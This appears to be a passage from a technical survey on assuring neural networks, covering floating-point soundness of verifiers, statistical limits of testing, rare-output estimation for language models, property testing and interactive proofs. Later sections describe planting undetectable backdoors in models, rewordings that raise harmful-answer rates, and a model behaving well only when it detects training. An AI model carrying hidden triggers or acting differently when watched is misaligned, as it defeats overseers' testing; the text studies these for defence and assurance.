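The calculations so far use exact real numbers, but computers use floating-point arithmetic, which rounds each result to a limited number of digits. This rounding affects both the verifier and the network it checks.

The verifier's own rounding is the easier problem. A verifier that uses intervals can round every lower limit down and every upper limit up, so the true value always stays between them. *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (2026) reports rechecking its robustness certificates for document classifiers this way. None of the certificates failed, and the limits moved by less than one part in a million. Reluplex had weaker protection. Its developers used floating-point arithmetic because exact arithmetic is usually at least ten times slower. They measured the accumulated error every 5,000 steps and corrected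 it if it grew too large, but acknowledged that this did not guarantee soundness.

The network's rounding is harder to deal with. Szász and colleagues use 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ to show how much the order of addition can matter. The exact answer is 1, but standard double precision can't store 2⁵³ + 1. A computer working from left to right rounds that sum to 2⁵³ and gets 0, while one that does the subtraction first gets 1.

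Researchers have proved that a verifier can be sound for a network's exact formula and still miss outputs that the deployed network produces. Every verifier they tested gave a false guarantee for at least one network designed to expose this problem.

Those networks were artificial. Rounding errors in an ordinary network are usually tiny, so a proof with a wide margin will probably hold despite them. For example, the tiny network's y never exceeds 2, far below the permitted 2.5. A proof that only just succeeds is less reliable. A company that gets a network from a source it doesn't trust also can't assume that the network is ordinary.

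A sound check of the deployed network has to account for the computer's precision, its rounding rules and the order in which it adds. If these are fixed, interval arithmetic that follows the same order gives valid limits. But computers that do many additions at once may add in a different order each time, so the verifier must allow for the worst order. Szász and colleagues suspect that finding it is NP-hard. As an alternative, they mention fixed-point arithmetic, in which the rounding error has a known limit. Other researchers are trying to certify floating-point networks directly, as in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026).

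Rounding also makes it harder to decide what counts as a counterexample. In earlier years, VNN-COMP accepted counterexamples that slightly broke the specification's rules. Suppose the specification for the tiny network is that y is at most 2 for every input in the allowed square, which is true. The input (1.00001, 0) lies just outside the square and gives y = 2.00002. If a judge accepts it as a counterexample, one tool could get credit for proving the property and another for refuting it.

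In 2026 the organisers required a counterexample's input to satisfy the precondition exactly, and they ran the network on it themselves using fixed versions of the software. If the output clearly violated the specification, the counterexample counted, and any tool that had answered "holds" lost points. If the output came within 0.0001 of a violation, the tool that submitted it still received full marks, but its answer could not be used to penalise other tools. This is a sensible compromise, although the organisers' own run is also subject to rounding, so it can't determine the exact answer in very close cases.

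The competition has no equivalent check for proofs. If a tool returns "holds" and nobody produces a counterexample, it gets 10 points whether or not the property is true. A new version of SoundnessBench, which contains deliberately hidden counterexamples, helps catch mistakes. On that benchmark, the organisers penalised alpha-beta-CROWN once and NeuralSAT eight times. In the longer term, Ladner and colleagues want every tool that returns "holds" to supply a proof that a separate program could check.

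## What can be concluded from running many tests?

Verifiers work poorly on large networks, but a tester can run a network of any size and check its answers. If the system passes enough tests, and the tests resemble real use, the results give an upper limit on how often it fails.

### A thousand tests without a failure

Suppose a system fails on a fraction p of the inputs it will receive in use, and a tester draws n of those inputs independently and at random. The chance that the system passes every test is (1 − p)ⁿ. A system that fails 1% of the time has a 37% chance of passing 100 tests in a row, so a perfect score on 100 tests is weak evidence that the failure rate is below 1%. The same system has about a 1 in 23,000 chance of passing 1,000 in a row.

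A limit with 95% confidence excludes every failure rate that would produce a perfect score less than 5% of the time. The highest rate that remains is given by:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For large n, this limit is very close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 1,000 passes, the exact limit is 0.299%, or one failure in 334 inputs, and the 3/n rule gives 0.3%. The 95% means that a tester who always uses this method will set the limit too low at most 5% of the time.

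The number of weights doesn't appear in the formula, so 1,000 passed tests are as informative about a very large language model as about the tiny network. The formula uses only the system's answers, whereas some formal property testers also read the weights.

Showing that a system's failure rate is ten times lower takes ten times as many tests. Showing that it fails less than once in a billion inputs takes about 3 billion tests in a row without a failure, which is 95 years at one test per second. The tests must also be independent. A thousand consecutive frames from one car's camera provide much less evidence than a thousand independent tests, because a network that handles one frame correctly will probably handle the next.

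### When some tests fail

Clopper and Pearson published the standard method for this case in 1934. It gives a range of failure rates instead of a single limit. For x failures in n tests and 95% confidence, the upper end of the range is the rate at which x or fewer failures would have a 2.5% chance:

C(n, 0)(1 − p)ⁿ + C(n, 1)p(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ + … + C(n, x)pˣ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ˣ = 0.025

The lower end is the rate at which x or more failures would have a 2.5% chance. For 1,000 tests, the ranges are:

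| Failures | Lowest rate | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.37% |
| 1 | 0.0025% | 0.56% |
| 10 | 0.48% | 1.83% |

When no tests fail, the upper limit on the failure rate is 0.37% instead of 0.3% because the method splits the 5% chance of error equally between the two ends of the range.

Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, applied this method to a chatbot's answers to a single prompt. At a setting that made the answers less random, they found no harmful ones, so the lower end of the range was zero. At a more random setting they found four, and the range jumped each time one appeared. A lower end of zero is little use to someone who suspects a small risk. The researchers also compute lower limits that don't depend on luck in sampling.

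A tester who repairs the system after a failure can't keep counting the earlier passes, because they came from a different system. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that a bad repair can make a program worse by any amount, so confidence in a repair requires another long run without failures. This is especially awkward for a trained network, because the usual repair is more training, which can change every weight.

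### One failure in a billion hours

A common requirement for critical aircraft systems is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini cite a calculation that, even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. Each aircraft has many critical systems, which raises the overall risk.

Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long it would take to test for a similar target, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour mission. A system that just met this target would run for an average of 10 billion hours, or 1.14 million years, before failing. Running 10,000 copies at once would reduce the average wait for the first failure to 114 years, but one failure is too few for a reliable estimate.

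Butler and Finelli of NASA also considered whether less testing would be enough if bugs were fixed as they appeared and future reliability was extrapolated from the improvement. In one experimental program, the chance of failure per input was 98% after the first fix and 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would reach the target after 23 fixes. Finding the last of those bugs would take about 340,000 years of testing at ten inputs per second.

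The exception is a system that makes few decisions and that testers can run quickly. If a system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected testing time falls to 1.3 years. This exception does not apply to a flight-control system, which receives at least ten inputs a second.

Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion with Bayesian statistics, which starts from a prior belief and updates it with the evidence. For an observer with no prior opinion, the chance that a system will run for another t hours after t₀ hours without a failure is:

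t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the system has a 50% chance of running another 1,000 without one, and about a one-in-a-million chance of running another billion. An observer can conclude from 1,000 hours of testing that the system has a 50% chance of running a million hours without a failure only if they essentially believed it would last that long before the test.

Driverless cars have the same problem at lower levels of reliability. If human drivers cause about one death per 100 million miles, roughly the American rate, then by the 3/n rule driverless cars must travel 300 million miles without a death just to show that they are no worse. Kalra and Paddock (2016) estimated in *Driving to Safety* that demonstrating reliability would take hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, and that the fleets of the time would need tens or even hundreds of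 years to drive that far.

A contributor to a 2025 mailing-list discussion, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, considers this calculation unrealistic because it ignores everything known about a car except its mileage. Developers take many precautions before a car reaches the road, and a Bayesian calculation can include the confidence those precautions justify. The objection seems right, but the contributor adds that strong claims remain hard to prove even with a Bayesian calculation, and that the final confidence depends heavily on the initial confidence.

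Industry standards have not resolved this difficulty. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing to validate the most critical software, but also recognises that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

Faster computers have helped somewhat by letting engineers simulate very long test runs, as Littlewood and Strigini noted in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), 20 years after their earlier paper. They also rejected the common reading that the earlier paper had set a fixed numerical limit on what testing can show. But with so many simulated tests, it matters more whether the simulator and the oracle that judges the answers are trustworthy. If an oracle detects only half of all failures, the tester needs twice as many passes to establish the same upper limit on the failure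 rate. If it wrongly reports a failure once in 1,000 tests, false alarms will far outnumber real failures that occur once in a million tests.

### What ordinary software can add

These limits also apply to conventional software, which Butler, Finelli, Littlewood and Strigini were writing about. But engineers of conventional software can add evidence by examining the program itself. If somebody had rigged a 64-bit adder to give a wrong answer for one pair of numbers, a billion random tests would almost certainly miss it, but an attempt to prove the adder correct would fail. A reviewer who reads the code can also ask why a strange branch is there.

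In 1993 Littlewood and Strigini thought proofs might eventually give almost complete assurance for small, well-understood problems, but they believed no problem qualified yet. At least one probably does now, and the seL4 kernel is a good candidate. Their other objection, that the formal description behind a proof may be wrong, still holds. In their 2011 review they complained that nobody records how often a "proved" property turns out to be false.

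Proofs about a trained network usually concern a different property from the one the tests measure. For example, a verifier might prove local robustness for one photograph, while the tests estimate how often the network misses a pedestrian. Reviewers also learn little from reading the weights, so they have to rely more on test results than they would for an ordinary program.

### Why code coverage stops working

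Testers of ordinary software also measure coverage, the share of a program's lines or branches that their tests have run. Suppose a tax program has a branch for people who moved abroad during the year, and no test runs it. The tests then provide no evidence about whether that branch works, and the coverage report shows the tester that it still needs a test. Even full coverage doesn't prove that a program is correct.

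A neural network has almost no gaps of this kind, because nearly every input runs the same operations. The 2017 paper "DeepXplore", which introduced a testing tool of the same name for neural networks, proposed neuron coverage as a replacement. Neuron coverage is the share of units that at least one test has switched on. A unit usually counts as switched on if its output exceeds a set threshold. This measure can be weak. In the tiny network, the input (0.5, 0.25) switches on both hidden units, so a single test achieves 100% neuron coverage while leaving three of the four activation patterns untried.

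A stricter measure could require a test for every pattern. The four example inputs used to introduce the tiny network cover every pattern, and none gives a y above 1, so all four would pass a specification that y never exceeds 1.5. But y is 2 at (1, 0), which has the same pattern as (0.5, 0.25). Covering a pattern therefore does not test every input that has it. A network with 300 units may also have far too many patterns to cover.

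Experiments with larger networks have been discouraging too. *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada et al., 2020) found that generating tests to increase neuron coverage exposed fewer defects and made the inputs less natural.

### When tests don't match real use

The 3/n rule assumes that test inputs follow the same distribution as inputs in real use. Littlewood and Strigini stress that a program's reliability depends on its environment. They note that the same operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another, and that nobody at the time knew how to predict a program's reliability in one environment from tests in another.

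Suppose a car's network always fails in heavy snow, and heavy snow appears in one of every 100,000 test pictures. The network will probably pass all of 1,000 tests, and the limit of 0.3% will be correct for pictures from that source. If the manufacturer sells the car in a place where one picture in ten shows heavy snow, the failure rate there will be at least 10%. More tests from the original source would lower the stated limit but make it no more relevant to the new place.

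Small differences in wording can affect a language model's answers just as much. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) had another model reword harmful requests without trying to defeat any safeguards. They estimated that Llama-3.1-8B had about a 1 in 8 million chance of giving a harmful answer when asked for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes. For the most dangerous of 25 rewordings, which asked for "the leading method to encourage xenophobic stances", the chance was 28%.

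The average failure rate is almost irrelevant when a user is adversarial. If one prompt in a billion defeats a safeguard, random testing will probably miss it, but an attacker can search for it, use it repeatedly and share it. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, also discuss how a model could look for signs that it is in training and behave well only during training.

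Wu and Hilton suggest testing on a distribution broad enough to give every possible real input at least a small probability. If no input is more than K times as likely in use as in the tests, the failure rate in use is at most K times the rate in the tests. But K may be huge. If K is a million, guaranteeing a failure rate below one in a million in use requires a rate below one in a trillion in the tests, which is too low to establish by counting passes.

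### Estimating failures too rare to observe

Importance sampling is one way to estimate such small probabilities. The tester makes failures more common in the tests, then gives each one less weight to compensate. Suppose a system always fails on one kind of input, which makes up one in a million real cases, and never fails on anything else. If the tester makes that kind half of the test inputs, 1,000 tests will produce about 500 failures. These inputs are 500,000 times as common in the tests as in real use, so the tester divides the observed failure rate of 500/1,000 by 500,000 to get an estimate of one in a million.

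The method works only if the tester can find inputs that cause failures. Wu and Hilton compared it with methods that don't need to find any. For three small language models with one, two and four layers, they estimated how often a random input would make the model rank a particular token (a word or part of a word) as the most likely next one. To find the true probabilities, they ran each model on about 4.3 billion inputs from each of eight sources. They picked tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, and limited each method to 65,536 runs of the model.

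One alternative, Quadratic Logit Decomposition, records the numbers inside the model just before it chooses a token. It splits each record into two parts and combines every first part with every second part. This turns 65,536 records into about 4.3 billion artificial ones, and the method counts how many would produce a given token. The method assumes that the two parts vary independently, which may not be true.

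Importance sampling gave the best estimates, and Quadratic Logit Decomposition also did better than ordinary sampling. Still, Wu and Hilton give a good reason to keep working on methods that don't search for failures. If a model scrambled its input with a secure cryptographic function, nobody could find an input that produces a chosen output, but treating the outputs as random would give a good estimate of that output's probability.

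The experiment was very different from a realistic safety test. The inputs were mostly meaningless strings of independently chosen tokens, and a developer worried about a single output token could block it. Harmful behaviour usually involves long answers or a series of actions.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found that the ranking of methods also depends on which errors matter more. They built a new estimator that breaks a rare event into stages, each common enough to measure. Nine stages, each with a one-in-ten chance, would give a probability of one in a billion. The new method was generally more accurate when overestimates and underestimates counted about equally. Quadratic Logit Decomposition did better when underestimates counted much more, because it tends to overestimate, which may be preferable in a safety test.

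Even the "true" probabilities in this benchmark are uncertain for the rarest events. An event with a probability of one in a billion should occur only about four times in 4.3 billion runs, so its measured rate is uncertain by about 48%. Parulekar and Liu used the same small models and describe their estimates as diagnostic evidence, not a safety guarantee.

### Rare answers to ordinary questions

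A chatbot can also give different answers to the same prompt, so testing each prompt once can miss a lot. Angell and colleagues gave five models 313 harmful requests and sampled 10,000 answers to each. They compared the results with a single answer in which the model always chose the most likely next token:

| Model | Requests with a harmful single answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
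|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

These are fairly small models, but the problem with single answers applies to any chatbot that samples its answers randomly. If a million people a day each send a prompt with a one-in-a-million chance of getting a harmful answer, the chatbot will give one harmful answer a day on average.

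Angell and colleagues used importance sampling to avoid sampling 10,000 answers every time. They altered a model's internal activations to make it less likely to refuse, sampled answers from the altered model, and weighted each harmful answer by how much less likely the original model was to produce it. This matched ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers, but it requires access to the model's weights and relies on another model to judge which answers are harmful.

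In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict from a small test how likely the worst prompt in a much larger deployment would be to produce a given behaviour. They call this likelihood, for any prompt, its elicitation probability. Their method extrapolates from the ten highest elicitation probabilities in the test set, assuming that the negative logarithm of the highest probability shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold.

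Suppose the highest probability is about e⁻⁸, or 0.03%, among 100 prompts and e⁻⁴, or 1.8%, among 1,000. The negative logarithm has halved from 8 to 4. If it keeps halving with each tenfold increase in prompts, the highest probability will be e⁻², or 14%, among 10,000 prompts and e⁻¹, or 37%, among 100,000. A developer could therefore expect a serious problem before any test prompt had reached 2%.

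Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a normal distribution to all the transformed probabilities, was too low 72% of the time.

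A factor of ten is a wide margin, but a forecast within it may still be good enough to warn a developer that a problem is coming. Most of the experiments measured the chance that the model would produce one specific sentence or keyword, because calculating it takes only a single run of the model. A smaller test sampled whole answers. In 75% of cases there, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the worst prompt would succeed more than half the time.

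The largest extrapolation was by a factor of about 1,000, whereas going from 1,000 test prompts to a billion real ones would require a factor of a million. Jones and colleagues also drew the test prompts and the "deployment" prompts from the same source. They did not study users who change their prompts in response to the model, as attackers do.

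## What does formal property testing add?

Counting failures requires an oracle that can judge every answer, and random tests usually miss very rare failures. Two fields with almost the same name offer ways around these problems. Software engineers use property-based testing to check a program against a general rule on many generated inputs. Property testing, a branch of complexity theory, studies how few queries are enough to distinguish an object that has a property from one that is far from having it.

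### Generated inputs and a general rule

An ordinary test pairs one input with its expected output. For a sorting program, the test might check that 3, 1, 2 becomes 1, 2, 3. In a property-based test, a generator produces many lists and an oracle checks that every output is in order. QuickCheck, a tool for Haskell, made the method popular. Hypothesis, a similar tool for Python, tries 100 inputs by default, according to *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests* (Naziri, Qin and colleagues, 2026). When an input fails, Hypothesis looks for a smaller one that also fails, because a smaller counterexample is easier to understand.

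Hypothesis lets programmers check properties without writing a full specification, as its maintainer, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, explains in *Formal Verification is Overrated*. But a sorting program that always returned an empty list would pass the test above, because an empty list is in order. Catching this bug requires also checking that the output contains exactly the items in the input. Even with good properties, passing 100 random tests only shows that the failure rate is likely below about 3%, by the 3/n rule, and only for inputs like those the generator produces.

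AI can now write many of these rules. In *Agentic Property-Based Testing*, Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues (2025) had Claude read the code of 100 Python packages, propose properties and test them. Claude produced 984 bug reports at an average cost of $5.56 each. The researchers reviewed 50 of the better-rated reports and judged 56% to be valid. One real bug was a function in NumPy, a mathematics library, that sometimes returned negative numbers when it never should. Claude also proposed the rule that Easter must fall on a Sunday. A date library broke this rule for some years in the Julian calendar, but its maintainers said that this was intended. Naziri and colleagues later used AI-written tests on ten larger programs, including databases and compilers, and the maintainers confirmed 65 new bugs.

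### Rules for when nobody knows the right answer

Metamorphic testing checks whether a program's answers to related inputs compare as they should, so a tester doesn't need to know any of the right answers. For example, sin(π − x) always equals sin(x), so if a program's results for the two differ by more than rounding error, at least one is wrong. T. Y. Chen, S. C. Cheung and S. M. Yiu proposed the method in 1998, according to *From Untestable to Testable* (2026).

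The tiny network has a similar rule. Changing the sign of x2 swaps the values of h1 and h2, so y stays the same. Suppose a training step lowers the weight from x1 to h1 from 1 to 0.98. The network still gives 0.99 at both (0.5, 0.25) and (0.5, −0.25), but it gives 0.51 at (−0.5, 1) and 0.50 at (−0.5, −1), which breaks the rule. A tester could notice this without knowing what y should be, but would need some reason to want the symmetry.

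*Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026) gives the rule that replacing a word with a synonym should not change whether a program classifies a sentence as positive or negative. Local robustness is a similar rule, and a verifier can sometimes prove that it holds for every small change to an input. Testing can cover much larger systems than verification can. In *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025), Cho, Ruberto and Terragni used 36 such rules to run about 560,000 tests on three language models.

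The rules used in metamorphic testing can be wrong. "Cheap" and "inexpensive" are synonyms, but a reviewer who calls a hotel cheap may be complaining. A program can also pass the synonym test by classifying every sentence as positive. Metamorphic testing is therefore good at finding inconsistencies but provides little evidence that consistent answers are correct.

### A test that needs three queries

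In property testing, complexity theorists study what passing a test proves about the whole object. The field grew out of a test by Manuel Blum, Michael Luby and Ronitt Rubinfeld for whether a function is linear.

Suppose f takes a string of 300 bits and returns one bit. Two strings are added bit by bit without carrying, so 1 + 1 = 0. The function is linear if f(x) + f(y) = f(x + y) for every x and y, which means f adds up a fixed selection of the input's bits. There are about 2 × 10⁹⁰ inputs, so nobody can check every pair. A tester picks x and y at random, queries f at x, y and x + y, and rejects f if the equation fails.

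The "and" function on two bits, which returns 1 only for the string 11, can fail the check that f(x) + f(y) = f(x + y). If x = 10 and y = 01, then f(x) + f(y) = 0 + 0 = 0, but f(x + y) = f(11) = 1.

A linear function always passes. Goldreich's *Lecture Notes on Linearity (Group Homomorphism) Testing* (2016) shows that if making f linear would require changing at least a fraction δ of its values, each round rejects f with probability at least δ. (This bound is for bits. For other kinds of addition, it is the smaller of δ/2 and 1/6.) A function that would need at least 1% of its values changed therefore has less than a 5% chance of passing 300 rounds, since 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.049. Those rounds take 900 queries, whether the strings have 300 bits or 300 million.

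Checking three points at a time reveals a surprising amount about the whole function. The proof defines a corrected function whose value at x is the most common value of f(x + y) − f(y) over all strings y. Goldreich shows that if f fails the test with probability ρ below 1/6, the corrected function is linear and differs from f on at most a fraction 2ρ of the inputs.

### How a single input escapes

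Passing the linearity test is strong evidence that f is close to some linear function, but it might be the wrong one. A function that always returns 0 is linear and passes every time. Passing also doesn't show that f is right at any particular input. If f is a linear function with its answer flipped at one of the 2³⁰⁰ inputs, each round has at most a 3 in 2³⁰⁰ chance of querying that input.

A linearity test needs to read only a few of a function's values because it doesn't have to detect small deviations from linearity. Deciding whether a function is exactly linear would require reading essentially every value, since any unread value might be the one that breaks the rule. A property tester must accept objects that have the property and reject those far from having it, each with a probability of at least 2/3, which repeating the test can raise. It may give either answer for anything in between.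 Objects far from having the property contain evidence against it in many places, so a random sample will probably include some.

Formal property testing is a poor match for safety because it is only guaranteed to detect systems that are far from having a property, and a chatbot that reveals how to build a weapon in response to just one prompt is extremely close to one that never does.

If f is meant to compute a linear function, its errors can be corrected. Instead of trusting f(x), a user can compute f(x + y) − f(y) for a random y. If f is wrong on 1% of inputs, this gives the right answer at least 98% of the time, even when f(x) is wrong, and a majority vote over many choices of y is more reliable still. This works because an exact equation links the correct answers at different inputs, and nobody knows such an equation for recognising pedestrians.

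### Testing a network by reading its weights

*Property Testing of Computational Networks* (Czumaj and Sohler, 2025) applies these ideas to neural networks. The tester queries individual weights instead of running the network on inputs.

Most of the results concern a network with n inputs, each 0 or 1, one hidden layer of m ReLU units, and no added constants. All weights lie between −1 and 1. The network answers 1 if its final sum is positive and 0 otherwise. The main property studied is that the network answers 0 to every input, which is useful to test because 1 could stand for a forbidden action. Testing whether two networks agree on every input is closely related, since they agree exactly when a network that computes the difference between them always gives 0.

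Distance from a property is measured with two numbers, ε and δ. A network is (ε, δ)-far from always answering 0 if changing at most a fraction ε of the weights in each layer cannot make it answer 0 on all but a fraction δ of the inputs. So ε limits how much of the network may be changed, and δ limits the fraction of inputs on which the changed network may still answer wrongly.

Deciding exactly whether the network ever outputs 1 is NP-hard, even with three hidden units. Czumaj and Sohler show this with the problem of splitting a list of whole numbers into two groups with equal sums. For the list 3, 5, 8, three inputs mark which numbers are in one group, and a fourth is set to 1. Two hidden units subtract the distance between the group's share of the total and one half, and the third adds 1/16, which is one divided by the total. If the group contains only 8, the final sum is 1/16, so the network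 outputs 1. If it contains 5 and 8, the sum is 1/16 − 5/16, so the network outputs 0. For a list with an even total, the network can output 1 only if an equal split exists.

(Sälzer and Lange's fast method for networks with few ReLU units doesn't apply here. It relies on inputs that can be fractions, whereas these must be exactly 0 or 1.)

The approximate question is much easier, at least in theory. The tester picks some inputs and hidden units at random and reads only the weights that connect them to each other and to the output. It scales up this small network to represent the full one and subtracts εnm/16 from the final sum. It then tries every setting of the chosen inputs and rejects the network if any setting still gives a positive sum.

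If a network is far from always answering 0, some input must give a final sum above εnm/8. Otherwise, changing a fraction ε of the weights could push the sum to 0 or below for almost every input, and the network wouldn't be far from always answering 0. The small network probably estimates that input's sum to within εnm/16, so the estimate stays positive after the subtraction. If the full network always answers 0, the subtraction probably cancels any positive sum that appears by chance in the small network.

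The number of queries grows in proportion to ln²(1/ελ)/ε⁶, where λ is the allowed chance of error, and does not depend on n or m. The theorem applies when ε is between 1/m and ½ and δ is at least e^(−n/16), which is tiny for a large network.

### What reading weights can catch

The tester can detect failures that random inputs would almost never reveal. One of Czumaj and Sohler's examples is a network that outputs 1 only if one group of input bits contains more than twice as many 1s as a second group. With 100,000 input bits and groups of 1,000 and 2,000, a random input typically has about 500 ones in the first group and 1,000 in the second, so the network outputs 0. The chance that a random input produces a 1 is below 1 in 10⁵⁴. But setting every bit in the first group to 1 and every bit in the second to 0 produces a 1, and the groups can be identified from the network's weights.

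This failure is easier for the tester to detect because many weights contribute to it. If a failure depends on few weights, or barely makes the final sum positive, the network can be close enough to a safe one that the tester accepts it.

The tester may also reject a network that always answers 0. Czumaj and Sohler prove that a tester that never makes this mistake needs at least a number of queries proportional to m, so the number of queries again depends on the size of the network.

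### Why the result is not yet a practical tool

The number of queries doesn't depend on the network's size, but with ε = 0.1 and a one-third chance of error, the constants in the published algorithm give more than 10²² queries. Czumaj and Sohler did not try to make the constants small, but even the smallest that their proof allows would give about 10¹⁸. The tester would also have to try every setting of millions of inputs. For any network of realistic size, reading all the weights takes less work than this. For networks with several hidden layers, the query count doesn't depend on the width of the layers, but each extra layer multiplies it by about 1/ε⁸, or 100 million when ε is 0.1.

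Being "close" is also a very weak guarantee. Czumaj and Sohler prove that every large network of the basic kind is close either to one that always outputs 0 or to one that outputs 1 unless all its inputs are 0. With 10,000 inputs, changing about 5% of the weights is enough to make any such network give the same output on 99% of inputs. Even a very useful network is therefore close to a useless one. Monotonicity also becomes trivial to test, because both of those functions are monotone. Every large network is thus close to monotone, and the tester can accept it without reading any weights.

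The results also assume that every combination of 0s and 1s is equally likely, which isn't true of real inputs, since random pixels almost never form a photograph. Complexity theorists therefore also study a distribution-free model, in which the inputs come from an unknown source that the tester can sample. Czumaj and Sohler prove that in this model, for any constant k, testing whether a network with n input bits always answers 0 takes a number of queries at least proportional to n^(1−1/k). Since k can be arbitrarily large, the number of queries must grow almost as fast as n.

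The proof for k = 2 uses a secret pairing of the inputs. In real use, exactly one pair is set to 1 and everything else is 0. One type of network has independent weights and almost certainly always answers 0. In the other type, paired inputs have matching weights to half of the hidden units, which is enough to make the network answer 1 in real use. Each weight looks equally random in both types, so the tester has to find a pair to tell the types apart, which takes about √n queries. Sampled inputs don't help much, because the tester reads them one bit at a time and nearly every bit is 0. Replacing the pairs with larger groups gives the stronger bounds.

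A deployed image classifier takes inputs that aren't limited to 0 and 1, has many layers and constants, and should not give the same answer for every input. Czumaj and Sohler's open problems include handling real-number inputs and testing a more interesting property, whether a network depends on only a few of its inputs. For now, their work is best seen as a theory of what one can learn about a whole network by examining a small part of it.

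### Checking a learner with less data than learning needs

Another line of research lets the tester question whoever trained the system. In *Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning*, Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues (2020) consider a client who buys a model from a company it doesn't trust. The client can estimate the model's error rate from a modest number of fresh examples. Judging whether an error rate of 15% is good is much harder, because that depends on the best rate any model of the same type could achieve. Estimating that best rate normally takes as much data as training a model.

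The company can help by proving that no model of that type could do much better. Suppose each input is a single number, and the allowed models answer 0 below some threshold and 1 above it. The company points to a range on the left where examples labelled 1 make up 10% of all the data, and a range further right where examples labelled 0 make up another 10%. A threshold low enough to get any left-hand examples right gets all the right-hand ones wrong, so every allowed model has an error rate of at least 10%. The client only has to check the two percentages, which takes few examples.

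Goldwasser and colleagues extend this to models with d thresholds side by side. Learning such a model requires a number of examples at least proportional to d, but checking the company's claims takes only about √d, ignoring logarithmic factors. If d is a million, checking takes roughly a thousand examples instead of a million. The client either rejects the company's claims or gets a model whose error rate is at most about twice the best possible. A dishonest company is very unlikely to fool the client, however much computing power it has.

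The saving isn't always available. The same paper constructs a type of model for which verification needs about as many examples as learning. And Shafer (2026), in *Interactive Proofs For Verifying ML*, cites a proof that the client always needs at least about √d examples, where d now measures the flexibility of any type of model. (It is the largest number of inputs that such models can label in every possible way.)

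As with Certigrad, a proof that the company ran its training program correctly would not show that the resulting model is good. Goldwasser and colleagues' approach checks the model itself. But the known protocols cover only models far simpler than today's large networks, and they guarantee only the average error, not the correctness of any single answer. *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024) addresses the lack of a guarantee for single answers by having a model prove individual answers to a verifier, which works only for tasks whose answers a verifier can check.

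### Planted behaviour that efficient tests cannot find

A dishonest company could also hide a mechanism called a backdoor in the model. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that pays a company to train a model for approving loans. The model performs well on the bank's tests, but with a secret key, the company can get any application approved by changing it slightly.

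The paper proves that some backdoors are undetectable by any efficient test ("efficient" means the same here as "fast" did for 3-SAT). There are two versions of the result:

| What the tester can examine | Models covered | What an efficient test cannot do | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's answers | Any classifier | Find a single input on which the original model and the altered one differ | Secure digital signatures exist |
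| The answers, weights and training data | Those from two simple training methods | Tell an altered model from an honest one | Certain problems about lattices, or about finding hidden structure in random data, are hard |

Most cryptographers believe assumptions like these, but nobody has proved them. The version for testers who can see the weights is more striking but covers a much narrower range of models. One of its two training methods produces ReLU networks with a single hidden layer. The paper leaves open whether the result extends to other popular training methods.

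The theorem also limits verifiers. Suppose an undetectable backdoor exists for some training method that produces robust models. Someone could then make a model that no efficient test can distinguish from an honestly trained one, even though a slight change to any input could alter its answer. A sound verifier can never certify the backdoored model as robust. If the verifier is also efficient, it can hardly ever certify the honest models either, because otherwise its answers could be used to tell the two apart. A valid proof about a particular network still holds, but an efficient verifier may be unable to find one for some honest networks.

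As a defence, the bank could require proof that the company followed an agreed training procedure, including its random choices. That could work when the company supplies only computing power, but it is much harder when the bank is also paying for the company's expertise in designing the procedure.

Another defence is to remove the backdoor without finding it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, 2024) uses an idea similar to the majority vote for linear functions, working out the correct answer at a suspicious input from the answers at other inputs. The method doesn't need the model's weights, but it requires the correct answers to follow a suitable mathematical pattern, which a bank would have trouble showing for good lending decisions.

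Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, shows that the theorem's protection doesn't extend to backdoors planted only through the labels of poisoned training data. Such a backdoor works only if the training procedure learns the rule that triggers it. A defender with as many labelled examples of the trigger as the attacker used could therefore run the same procedure and learn the rule too. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, attacker and defender both succeeded when the rule was easy to learn, and both did no better than chance when it was cryptographically hard. However, the result only covers reconstructing a trigger from known examples, which a defender who doesn't suspect a backdoor won't have.

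## Can anything be proved about a large language model?

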